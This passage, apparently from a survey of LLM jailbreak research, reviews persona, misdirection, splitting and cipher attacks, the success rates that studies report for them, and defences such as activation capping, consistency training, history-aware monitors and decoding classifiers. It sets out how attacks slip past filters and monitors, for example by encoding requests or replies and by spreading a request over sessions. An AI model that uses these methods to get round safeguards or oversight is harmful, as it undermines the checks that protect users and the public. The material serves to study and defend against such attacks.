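If a persona attack works by moving a model away from its assistant character, holding it there should make the attack fail. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in its normal voice and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and calculated

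assistant axis = average of h in the normal voice − average of h across the roles

where h is again the list of activations. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end of this direction, and bards and ghosts lie near the other.

The researchers then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful question. These drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made harmful answers much rarer.

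A constant push also alters answers that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far away. Let v̂ be the assistant axis scaled to length one, and let p = v̂ · h be the model's current position along it. If p is below a threshold τ,

new h = h + (τ − p) v̂

and otherwise h stays the same. With a threshold of 5, a position of 3 moves up to 5, while a position of 8 doesn't change. Capping several layers at once in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut is far from a complete defence, since it would reduce a success rate of 80% only to 32%. The researchers also chose the best of many settings by its results on these tests, so the effect on new attacks may be smaller.

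Yoo and colleagues provide independent support. In their test with the AIM prompt, steering Qwen3-32B towards its assistant character lowered the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering it away raised the rate to 57.7%. But they also found that the axis differs between languages. In all 30 other languages they examined, Qwen's ordinary responses fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues set using English. A cap with that threshold would therefore interfere with ordinary conversation in those languages.

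Lu and colleagues found that distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers only moderately. They assigned a role in one message and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first answer lay from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Because angels and demons lay about equally far from the assistant, a cap on distance alone would restrain both, even though demons gave more harmful answers.

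Personas and stories may also need different defences. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a small Gemma model's normal replies with its replies in assigned roles and its stories about invented characters. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that a core of features associated with the assistant persisted in the roles but not in the story characters. They studied emotional conversations rather than jailbreaks, so the consequences for safety are uncertain. But a defence that assumes the assistant is still present beneath the character might work better for roles than for stories.

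In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening the model's refusal signal stopped jailbreaks that used stories more reliably than those that used personas. With a persona, the model sometimes began with a refusal and then carried on in character. Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together worked better than either alone.

### What these defences cost writers

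None of the four capability tests that Lu and colleagues used measures creative writing. In their conversations, general help with writing kept models close to the assistant, but requests for a particular author's voice moved them away, and a cap would start to act there. Their examples also show that a safer answer can be worse fiction. When asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, Llama suggested vandalism while speaking as an eco-extremist, but suggested boycotts when steered towards the assistant. Danilov and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem. When they strongly amplified some assistant features, their model described how it would play a role or tell a story instead of doing it.

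Models already play villains badly without any such intervention. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time portray 800 characters from existing fiction, and a judge model scored how faithful each portrayal was. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often turned a subtle manipulator into someone who shouts and threatens. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because Claude models ranked much lower for villains than for general conversation. That is only a correlation, since they did not compare the same model with and without safety training, and villains may simply be harder to write.

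Training can make a model far more resistant than capping did, but it can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered inside a jailbreak, including role-play. They then trained the model to give the disguised requests the same refusals it gave the plain ones. On one set of mixed jailbreaks, this reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The trained model also refused substantially more harmless prompts that looked harmful.

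A gentler version of the training made the model's activations, rather than its words, match those for the plain request. The two versions compare as follows, averaged over two test sets for each measure:

| Training on | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| The activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts to the training would reduce the false refusals, but they did not test this. Fiction poses a further problem, because consistency training treats the frame as irrelevant. That is right for working instructions, which are as dangerous in a story as outside it. But a fictional frame can also change what the user is asking for. For example, a model might properly refuse to write a threatening letter for someone to post but agree to write one for a character in a novel.

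A defence against role-play therefore has to check what information an answer would give someone outside the story. The detective-novel assistant could let the inspector reminisce about the suspects and his mistakes, and withhold only the murderer's name. To test such a defence, researchers would need pairs of scenes with the same characters and the same menace, where only one scene contains usable information. They would also need to count both the dangerous scenes the defence misses and the harmless ones it disrupts.

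## Experiments on misdirection: false purposes, harmless-looking tasks and split requests

Most role-play attacks leave the harmful request readable, whereas a misdirection attack removes some of the evidence a defender would use to recognise it. Misdirection has four main forms, which the detective-novel assistant can illustrate.

An attacker who uses a false purpose makes the request openly but lies about the reason. For example, a reader asks for the murderer's name and says she needs it to proofread the last chapter. A change of task hides the request itself. The reader asks for a table of every character's movements that night, which includes the murderer's name without her asking for it. Attacks that recast a request as code or a form to complete often work this way. An attacker can also place the request among harmless ones, as when the reader asks who committed the murder among nineteen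 questions about the costumes and the food. Splitting spreads the request over several messages. The reader asks who had a key to the library, then who left dinner early, then who lost a glove. No single answer names the murderer, but together they leave only one suspect.

| Form | What the defender loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | A reliable account of why the user is asking | The request, the answer, and whether the stated purpose needs so much detail |
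| Change of task | An open request for the forbidden information | The information in the finished answer |
| Harmless surroundings | A strong signal from the text as a whole | The harmful passage and the part of the answer that responds to it |
| Splitting | Any one message that reveals the goal | The sequence of messages and the combined answers, if the system keeps them |

An output classifier can therefore look for the harmful information in the first three forms, because that information still has to appear in an answer. When a request is split, however, each answer may be harmless too.

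Filters that read only the prompt do worst when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tried eight published attacks on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. A second copy of each model acted as a filter and rated every prompt from definitely harmful to definitely harmless. On average, the filters passed 2% of the prompts that hid the request in program code, 53% of those that claimed to be for security training and 75% of those that asked about the harmful act as history. GPT-5 rated one of the historical prompts definitely harmless, on the grounds that it showed an academic interest.

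A prompt that passes the filter may still fail to get a harmful answer from the model. GPT-4o, acting as the filter, passed 99% of the prompts that falsely claimed to be for security training, but the copy that had to answer them gave no harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 also passed 99%, but gave harmful answers to 35%.

*Deceptive Delight* (2024), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports on attacks that place harmful topics among harmless ones. The attacks had an average success rate of 65% in 8,000 cases across eight models with content filters switched off, compared with 6% for the harmful topics alone.

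In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that disguising a harmful request as a different task rearranges the harmful goal but can't remove it, because the target model has to recover the goal in order to answer. In their defence, a model reduces the prompt to a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and checks what the rebuilt version is missing. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original. On one set of attacks, the defence cut the success rate from 29% to 10%, and it wrongly blocked about 2% of ordinary requests. But the outline check can detect little in a prompt that simply tells a lie in ordinary prose.

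### When honest and dishonest users send the same words

Suppose someone asks an assistant to list common scams, explaining that their parents may have fallen for one. A worried daughter or a fraudster looking for ideas might send this message. If their wording is identical, a system that reads only the message has to treat them alike, however capable it is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) uses the term "dual-use dilemma" for questions whose harmfulness depends on who asks them.

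Imagine that 1,000 people send this message and 10 of them are fraudsters. If the system refuses a share r of the messages, then on average

fraudsters helped = 10 × (1 − r)

honest users refused = 990 × r

Answering everyone helps all 10 fraudsters, and refusing everyone turns away 990 honest people. Refusing half of the messages at random stops five fraudsters and turns away 495 honest people. Both refusal policies turn away 99 honest people for every fraudster they stop.

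In practice, the two groups send many different messages, and only some of them coincide. Let H(m) be the share of honest users' messages that have the wording m, let D(m) be the same share for dishonest users, and let r(m) be the probability that the system refuses that wording. Then

missed attacks = sum over all m of D(m) × (1 − r(m))

false refusals = sum over all m of H(m) × r(m)

For any one wording, the two errors add up to a weighted average of D(m) and H(m), which can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Therefore

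missed attacks + false refusals ≥ sum over all m of the smaller of D(m) and H(m)

The right-hand side measures how much the two groups' wording overlaps. If the overlap is zero, a perfect filter is possible. If it is 40%, a system that misses only 10% of attacks must refuse at least 30% of honest requests. If attackers copy honest users' wording perfectly, the overlap is 100%, and no filter can do better than refusing at random. Better classifiers can reduce a system's errors to this limit, but lowering the limit requires further evidence.

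Which error is worse depends on the stakes. If a share p of the people who send a message are dishonest, refusing it does more good than harm when

p × harm from helping a dishonest user > (1 − p) × benefit to an honest user

If p is 1%, refusing is better only if helping one fraudster does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one honest user does good. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests, after explaining the risks of answering and of refusing. For the question about scams, 54% favoured an answer and 14% a refusal. For a question about how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 13% favoured an answer and 66% a refusal. For a question about how hackers had broken into a website, the largest group (42%) was neutral or unsure. A single threshold for all subjects would not match these preferences.

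The calculation also assumes that the system must either answer in full or refuse. A list of warning signs would help the daughter a good deal, but it would help a fraudster less than a ready-made script. Xu and colleagues point out that a limited answer can be both safe and useful even when the two requests are worded identically. A limited answer works less well when both users need the same details, as when a programmer must understand a security flaw to repair it.

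An assistant could also ask about the user's purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) compares how much help 14 models give before and after a user clarifies a harmless purpose, which provides a way to measure the benefit to honest users. But the more weight a model gives to an explanation it can't check, the more a liar gains by inventing one.

### People against defences built for automated attacks

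By 2024, researchers had reported that automated attacks, most of which sent a single prompt, had success rates close to zero against several new defences. Li, Han and colleagues tested four of these defences against human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Each was a modified version of the same small model, Llama 3 8B, without separate safety classifiers.

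Experienced red-teamers tried to obtain 240 harmful behaviours from each model through an ordinary chat. They had 30 minutes for each behaviour and couldn't see the model's internals. If an attempt succeeded only partly, or a reviewer rejected it, another red-teamer started over, with at most three red-teamers per behaviour. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm every success. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. The automated figures for the fourth, CYGNET, come from its developers' paper.

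| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | At least one automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

CYGNET looked safer than RR in the automated tests but failed more often than RR against human attackers. The best tactic depended on the defence. One red-teamer relied on a favourite tactic against CYGNET, then found that it almost never worked against LAT.

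About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, but the study can't separate the effect of the extra turns from human skill and persistence, because no group of people was limited to a single message. Li and colleagues also warn against a one-to-one comparison between people and software. The people could hold a conversation, change the model's randomness setting and hand a failed task to a colleague. The automated attacks each used a single turn, though some had access to the model's internals. The reviewing procedures also differed, and CYGNET may have run with different standing instructions in the two tests.

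*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later found that the same conversations often worked at least as well when merged into a single prompt, although its overall score compared the best of three merged versions with one original.

The attackers also used tactics other than splitting. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, each labelled with its main tactic. This was a series of harmless-looking steps in 109 of them (20%) and a direct request in 146 (27%). The study is therefore better evidence about adaptive human attackers than about misdirection in particular.

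### Inferring intent from a whole conversation

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of splitting, using 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. In the attack, a weak model without safeguards divides each question into harmless-looking parts, puts them to a stronger model separately, and combines the replies. GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and between 1% and 19% under four kinds of jailbreak. Splitting raised this to between 45% and 51%, though some of those answers may be lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice.

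On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less, the four jailbreaks scored 86% to 89%, while splitting scored 79% to 82%. Splitting therefore gained most on the model that was best at refusing open requests.

A classifier can miss a harmful goal even when it is given all the parts of a split request together. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested four safety classifiers on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use tools to act on a computer. Each step of a task looked legitimate on its own. From the first step alone, no classifier flagged more than 4% of the tasks. Given all the steps, the best classifier flagged 27% and the other three flagged 15% to 17%. Those three were different sizes of the same classifier, so a larger model alone would probably not have solved the problem.

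Monitors that also read what the agent does have performed much better, though on different tasks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used language models to monitor 1,165 simulated conversations, half of which pursued a harmful goal split into 3 to 13 requests. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one given the whole history caught 96%.

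But the monitor with the history often flagged the agent too soon, sometimes for preparatory steps that caused no harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured how often the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the end of the task.

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78% | 33% |
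| Whole history, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Whole history, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |

On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The detection rates may be inflated, because a single model wrote all of the agents' messages and the main tests included no attacker trying to evade the monitors.

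Real conversations are harder to classify than simulated ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) reused the 537 human jailbreaks to test a detector that computes how a model's parameters would have to change to make an agreeable reply more likely, then compares this change with the pattern for known harmful prompts. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless chats used for comparison were invented, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real chats. A threshold that flagged 9% of the invented chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

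Adding conversation history made this detector worse. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 51% of the jailbreaks when it scored each user message separately, but only 32% when it scored them together as one text. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages diluted the signal, much as harmless text does within a single prompt. A language model reading the history can relate one message to another, whereas this detector produces a single score for the whole text. On a small Qwen model, however, the joined text worked best, though its AUROC was only 0.59.

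The same detector did no better than chance on 149 successful automated attacks that escalated gradually. It read only the user's messages, and the harmful material tended to appear first in the model's replies in these attacks. A classifier would have to read both sides of the conversation to catch such an attack.

The model answering the user also reacts to the conversation history, but partly by following precedent, which is weak evidence of what the user wants. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, gave eight models 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions from a public forum. The models complied 75% of the time when asked directly. Compliance fell to 58% when the researchers inserted a false history in which the assistant had already refused the question, and rose to 81% when the history showed acceptance instead. In a smaller test, models complied more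 often even after the acceptance of an unrelated task than after a refusal (68% against 42%).

In another of their tests, a dialogue that moved step by step from an explanation to a small demonstration lowered compliance from 74% to 57%. But two of the eight models complied more, and compliance with plainly harmless requests fell from 199 of 200 to 180. The dialogue also kept the original request in view, so the result doesn't show that the models would recognise a goal an attacker had hidden by splitting it.

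### Using the history, the combined result and the user's identity

An attacker can start a new conversation for each part of a request, so a defence against split requests needs to keep information from earlier conversations. Brown and colleagues argue for keeping a record for each user, which lets a company block one account without restricting everyone else. They acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts.

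The defence also has to select what is relevant from that record, because combining everything can make a harmful pattern harder to detect. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tests a system that retrieves related past questions and uses a classifier to judge whether together they support a harmful task. A classifier with 14 billion parameters raised fewer false alarms than those with 8 billion, but it missed more harmful goals. Retrieval gives the classifier more evidence, but developers still have to balance false alarms against missed harmful goals.

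Once the defence has gathered the relevant messages, it should judge what the user has obtained separately from what the user seems to want. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives each conversation one label for harmful intent and another for harmful content. The labels differ when the model refuses someone who is probing the system (intent without content) or produces harmful material in response to an innocent request (content without intent). If the model had refused in a conversation that Pramod's monitors flagged, a company using separate labels could record the attempt without interrupting the conversation. Before each reply, the detective-novel assistant could similarly check whether the new answer, combined with its earlier ones, would leave only one suspect.

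None of this separates two users whose whole conversations are identical, because that requires evidence from outside the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and checking whether the user has credentials for the relevant category. A bank's fraud investigator could then receive details that the assistant withholds from unverified users. In the inequality, m would include the user's verified identity as well as the wording, and the overlap would shrink as long as attackers couldn't obtain the credentials. The worried daughter has no credentials, so her best hope is still a limited answer that lists the warning signs.

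## Experiments on encoding: ciphers, unusual scripts and other languages

Misdirection leaves a prompt readable, whereas encoding hides its wording from some defences but not from the model.

Suppose a reader asks the detective-novel assistant "Who is the murderer?" with every letter moved one place along the alphabet:

Xip jt uif nvsefsfs?

A word filter set to block "murderer" lets the encoded question through. A safety classifier does more than match words, but if it was trained mainly on ordinary prose, it is unlikely to connect this string with a spoiler. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that encoded prompts look much like harmless ones to a classifier that compares texts by meaning. A capable model can still recover the question by shifting the letters back.

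One possible defence is to block text that looks like nonsense. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested this on GPT-4o with a filter that rejects improbable text. The model exactly decoded 90% of harmless texts in a letter-shift cipher without the filter but only 10% with it, so the filter blocked most harmless uses of the cipher. It had no such effect on Morse code, which an attacker could have used instead.

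### When the answer is encoded too

If the model replies in plain English, an output classifier can read the reply even when the prompt was encoded. Maskey and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decode harmful questions and tested the classifier Llama Guard on the prompts and on the replies. When Llama Guard read only the prompts, GPT-4o decoded 73% of the letter-shifted questions exactly, compared with 76% without a classifier. When it read the replies, the figure fell to 7%, while harmless texts were almost unaffected. The researchers count many of these blocks as false refusals, because GPT-4o had been asked only to decode the questions, not to answer them.

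An attacker can remove this advantage by asking for an encoded reply. That may also weaken the model's own refusals. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 was most vulnerable when both the request and the reply were in Base64.

Some codes are harder for an output classifier to interpret than others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a reader can understand many encodings, including Base64, without seeing the prompt. A private code, such as the harmless-sounding names that attackers gave to sensitive chemicals, can be understood only with the prompt. If a user of the detective-novel assistant named each suspect after a flower, the reply "It was the tulip" would reveal the murderer only to someone who had read the prompt.

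### Reading the code and recognising the harm

For an encoding attack to work, the model has to decode the request and then fail to refuse it. In a simple model,

attack success rate = d × (1 − r)

where d is the share of encoded requests the model can decode, and r is the share of those that it recognises as harmful and refuses. The table uses invented numbers.

| Model | Decodes (d) | Recognises and refuses (r) | Attack succeeds |
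|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Middling | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strong | 99% | 95% | 5% |

The weak and strong models would get the same score in a test, but the weak one is safe only because it can't read the encoded request. If its developer improved its reading without improving its refusals, it would become as exposed as the mid-level model. Susceptibility to encoded requests can therefore rise before it falls as models become more capable.

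Maskey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on decoding. They tested five models from 2024 by giving them harmless texts and harmful questions in nine ciphers and asking for the plain text. These are the shares of messages that each model decoded exactly when the cipher shifted the letters.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% |
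| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 30% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% |

Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro could hardly read the cipher, so an attacker would have gained little by using it on them. Inability to read encoded text may also help explain why encoding did so poorly against the small model in the Italian challenge. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the ciphers that are common in their pretraining text. All five models failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare and makes a text about eight times longer in tokens. However, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an unfamiliar cipher without extra training, and that their safeguards weaken when they use it.

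The gap between the two columns roughly indicates whether a model recognised the harm. Maskey and colleagues also scored how closely each output matched the original text, character by character, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude scored 0.70 on the harmful questions, about what we would expect if it decoded two-thirds of them perfectly and refused the rest. GPT-4o scored 0.97, so it decoded nearly everything, with small mistakes.

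Claude did not react this way to every cipher it could read. When the cipher reversed the alphabet, Claude decoded 90% of harmless texts exactly and still scored 0.92 on harmful questions, so it can't have refused many of them. It seems to have recognised harm much more often in one cipher than in another, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

OpenAI trained its model o1 to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which o1 received an encoded request for help in avoiding the police, decoded it, identified the encoding as a trick and refused. OpenAI chose the example, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

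An attacker can also adjust the difficulty of the code to suit the model. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) found that success peaked at an intermediate difficulty, because models garbled harder codes and refused easier ones more often. It also found that the peak was higher for the more capable models in a family.

### Why text drawn as pictures works

The ArtPrompt attack draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Its inventors, Jiang and colleagues, thought it worked because models interpret text by its meaning and not its layout. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out that models generally can't read such pictures unaided, and that ArtPrompt guides them through the decoding in detail. They argue that the picture is incidental, and that the attack works because the model has to recover the word as one step in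 a larger task, so the word need not appear in the prompt.

To test this, they replaced the picture with ten other puzzles, including ciphers, riddles and short programs. They then compared the most effective forms with ArtPrompt on a standard set of harmful requests. The middle column gives the range across GPT-4o and three Llama models.

| How the prompt gives the sensitive word | Attack success rate | Detected by Llama Guard 3 |
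|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1–6% | 98% |
| As a picture | 27–30% | 83% |
| In Base64 | 45–73% | 61% |
| In the phonetic alphabet | 61–84% | 35% |
| Through program code | 74–91% | 7% |

The picture is clearly unnecessary, since the other forms did better. Whether decoding explains the results is less clear, because these attacks hide only a small part of the request, and a model might guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence. Berezin and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing the encoded word with random letters, but they leave that to future work. A keyword filter detected none of the encoded prompts, but this was certain in advance because its list consisted of the words the attack had replaced.

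Their results also illustrate the ability condition. For one request, they varied how much the prompt helped with the puzzle. The average success rates without an added persona were as follows.

| Help with the puzzle | GPT-4o | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| The solution, in plain words | 17% | 88% |
| A partial hint | 37% | 44% |
| None | 36% | 43% |

Mistral Nemo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers most often when it had nothing to work out. GPT-4o gave harmful answers least often in that case, probably because the sensitive word was visible and triggered a refusal.

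### The jailbreak tax

Even if a model decodes a harmful request and complies, its answer may be worse than its answer to a plain question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

Cunningham and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax, the relative drop in accuracy under a jailbreak, for two attacks that scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Under the two attacks it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly, a tax of 56% and 34%. If every jailbreak reduced accuracy this much, a developer might accept some successful attacks because the answers would be poor.

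Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used role-play, injected instructions or strings of text found by software. Most came from experienced red-teamers, through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or specialist organisations, and the rest came from published research.

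They applied these jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the newest, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum thinking effort. The tasks were five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, biological knowledge, laboratory protocols, DNA cloning and virology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result, because a real attacker would do the same. The table shows their results averaged over the five sets.

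| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 8% |

The average accuracy loss from jailbreaking fell from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. But its losses varied widely between sets. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on the cloning questions and didn't fall at all on the protocol questions.

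The jailbreak tax from role-play and injected instructions dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed below 10%, while the tax from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. A few ciphers still caused a substantial loss in every model, although the stronger models handled Base64 and Morse code with almost none. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and Haiku 4.5 often failed at decoding, before it reached the science.

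Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. The average tax was 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biological knowledge questions, which mostly test recall. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five sets of questions and they also differed in length and subject.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, though an attacker with a better method might lose less performance. When the researchers encoded only the instructions, the model decoded them once and did the rest in plain text, where a monitor could read it. They therefore told it to keep working in the cipher,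 but it complied in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

These figures show how good an answer would be if an attack succeeded, not how often attacks succeed. The questions were harmless, and static encodings now almost always fail on Anthropic's models when the request is harmful.

To see which jailbreaks might succeed, Zhu and colleagues tried 25 harmful biology prompts with each one and checked whether Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchange. With most of the jailbreaks, it blocked nearly all exchanges. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of exchanges past it, but they also reduced the model's ability by about a third, so a code that was hard for the classifier was usually hard for the model too. An exchange could also pass because the model had refused or written nonsense.

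Attackers can avoid this trade-off without using a cipher. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, searches for text that misleads the classifier when placed before an otherwise unchanged question. It got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past the classifier, with a tax below 5%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers when arguing that a model is safe to release. They studied only Claude models, but developers of other models would need separate evidence before relying on that argument.

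### The same attacks in English and Chinese

A foreign language can act as a code against a filter that works only in English. Leading models read Chinese well, however, so if they are easier to jailbreak in Chinese, the weakness is probably in how they recognise or refuse harmful requests.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, put 32 forbidden questions to four models in both languages. They used six versions of each question and repeated each version 25 times, which produced 38,400 responses. Their abstract calls the 32 questions "types of jailbreak attacks", but the attacks were combinations of role-play, harmless surroundings, a request for arguments on both sides and a prescribed opening. The full combination had these success rates:

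| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.3% | 79.7% |

Huang and colleagues say that Chinese prompts consistently succeeded more often, but Gemini was more vulnerable in English, including when they left out the request for arguments on both sides (48% against 34% in Chinese). Averaged over the four models, the gap between the languages was only 7 points. Leaving out that request lowered the average success rate from 69% to 30%, so the framing mattered far more than the language.

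DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max come from Chinese companies and do very well on tests of Chinese, yet they were the two most vulnerable models in that language. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training misses Chinese euphemisms and double meanings. That explanation doesn't fit their test well, because the questions were close translations from English. Weaker safety training in Chinese would also explain the result, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

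Training a model on refusals in more languages can make it easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training smaller models on a larger model's refusals in several languages. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against every smaller model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the more ambiguous refusals from the training data reduced this increase and sometimes reversed it.

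### Decoding before judging

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed a decoder in front of Llama Guard and trained the classifier further on jailbreaks. The combination blocked 94% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 58% for the best existing classifier they tested. The rate fell by 19 percentage points without the decoder and by 35 without the extra training, so decoding accounted for only part of the improvement. The decoder handles only three disguises (Base64, shifted letters and Zulu), so an attacker could use a different one.

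A more general approach is to have the target model decode the message, since the attack depends on that model being able to read it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Blind, Not Weak* with models that accept images. Classifiers that read only text blocked none of the harmful requests drawn inside images, but they blocked 67% to 90% when the target model first transcribed the images.

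However, restating a request in plain words can remove the evidence that it is harmful. The classifiers blocked 97% of plain harmful requests, but only 18% to 27% of those that the model had translated back from program code. An attacker who could choose among eleven encodings still succeeded on about 70% of requests against the strongest classifier with decoding. Checking the text both before and after decoding lowered the attacker's success rate to between 43% and 69%, but with most of the classifiers the system then refused 83% to 91% of a difficult set of harmless requests.

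Checking the prompt also fails if the harmful instructions become readable only later. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported in August that encrypted prompts had got past both models' safeguards.

A defence therefore also has to check what the answer means, using the prompt to decode it if it is in a private code. Before the detective-novel assistant sends "It was the tulip", a classifier should identify which suspect "the tulip" refers to. If it can't, the publisher could withhold the reply, though this would disappoint a few readers who only wanted to play with ciphers.

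## Benchmarks that run many attacks on many models

The experiments on single tactics used different requests, models and judges, which makes their success rates hard to compare. For example, Base64 had a higher success rate against GPT-4o than role-play had against Minerva 7B, but that doesn't show that encoding is the stronger tactic. A benchmark removes some of these differences by applying many attacks to the same requests, sending them to many models and using the same judge for every answer. The results form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, that shows whether an attack that works on one model also works on another.

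### Thirty published attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry because new attacks appear faster than engineers can add them to benchmarks. In their system, AI agents read a paper, write code for the attack it describes and check the code against the paper. The whole process takes 28 minutes on average. Success rates for the 30 rebuilt attacks differed from the published rates by 5.7 percentage points on average; some were higher and others lower.

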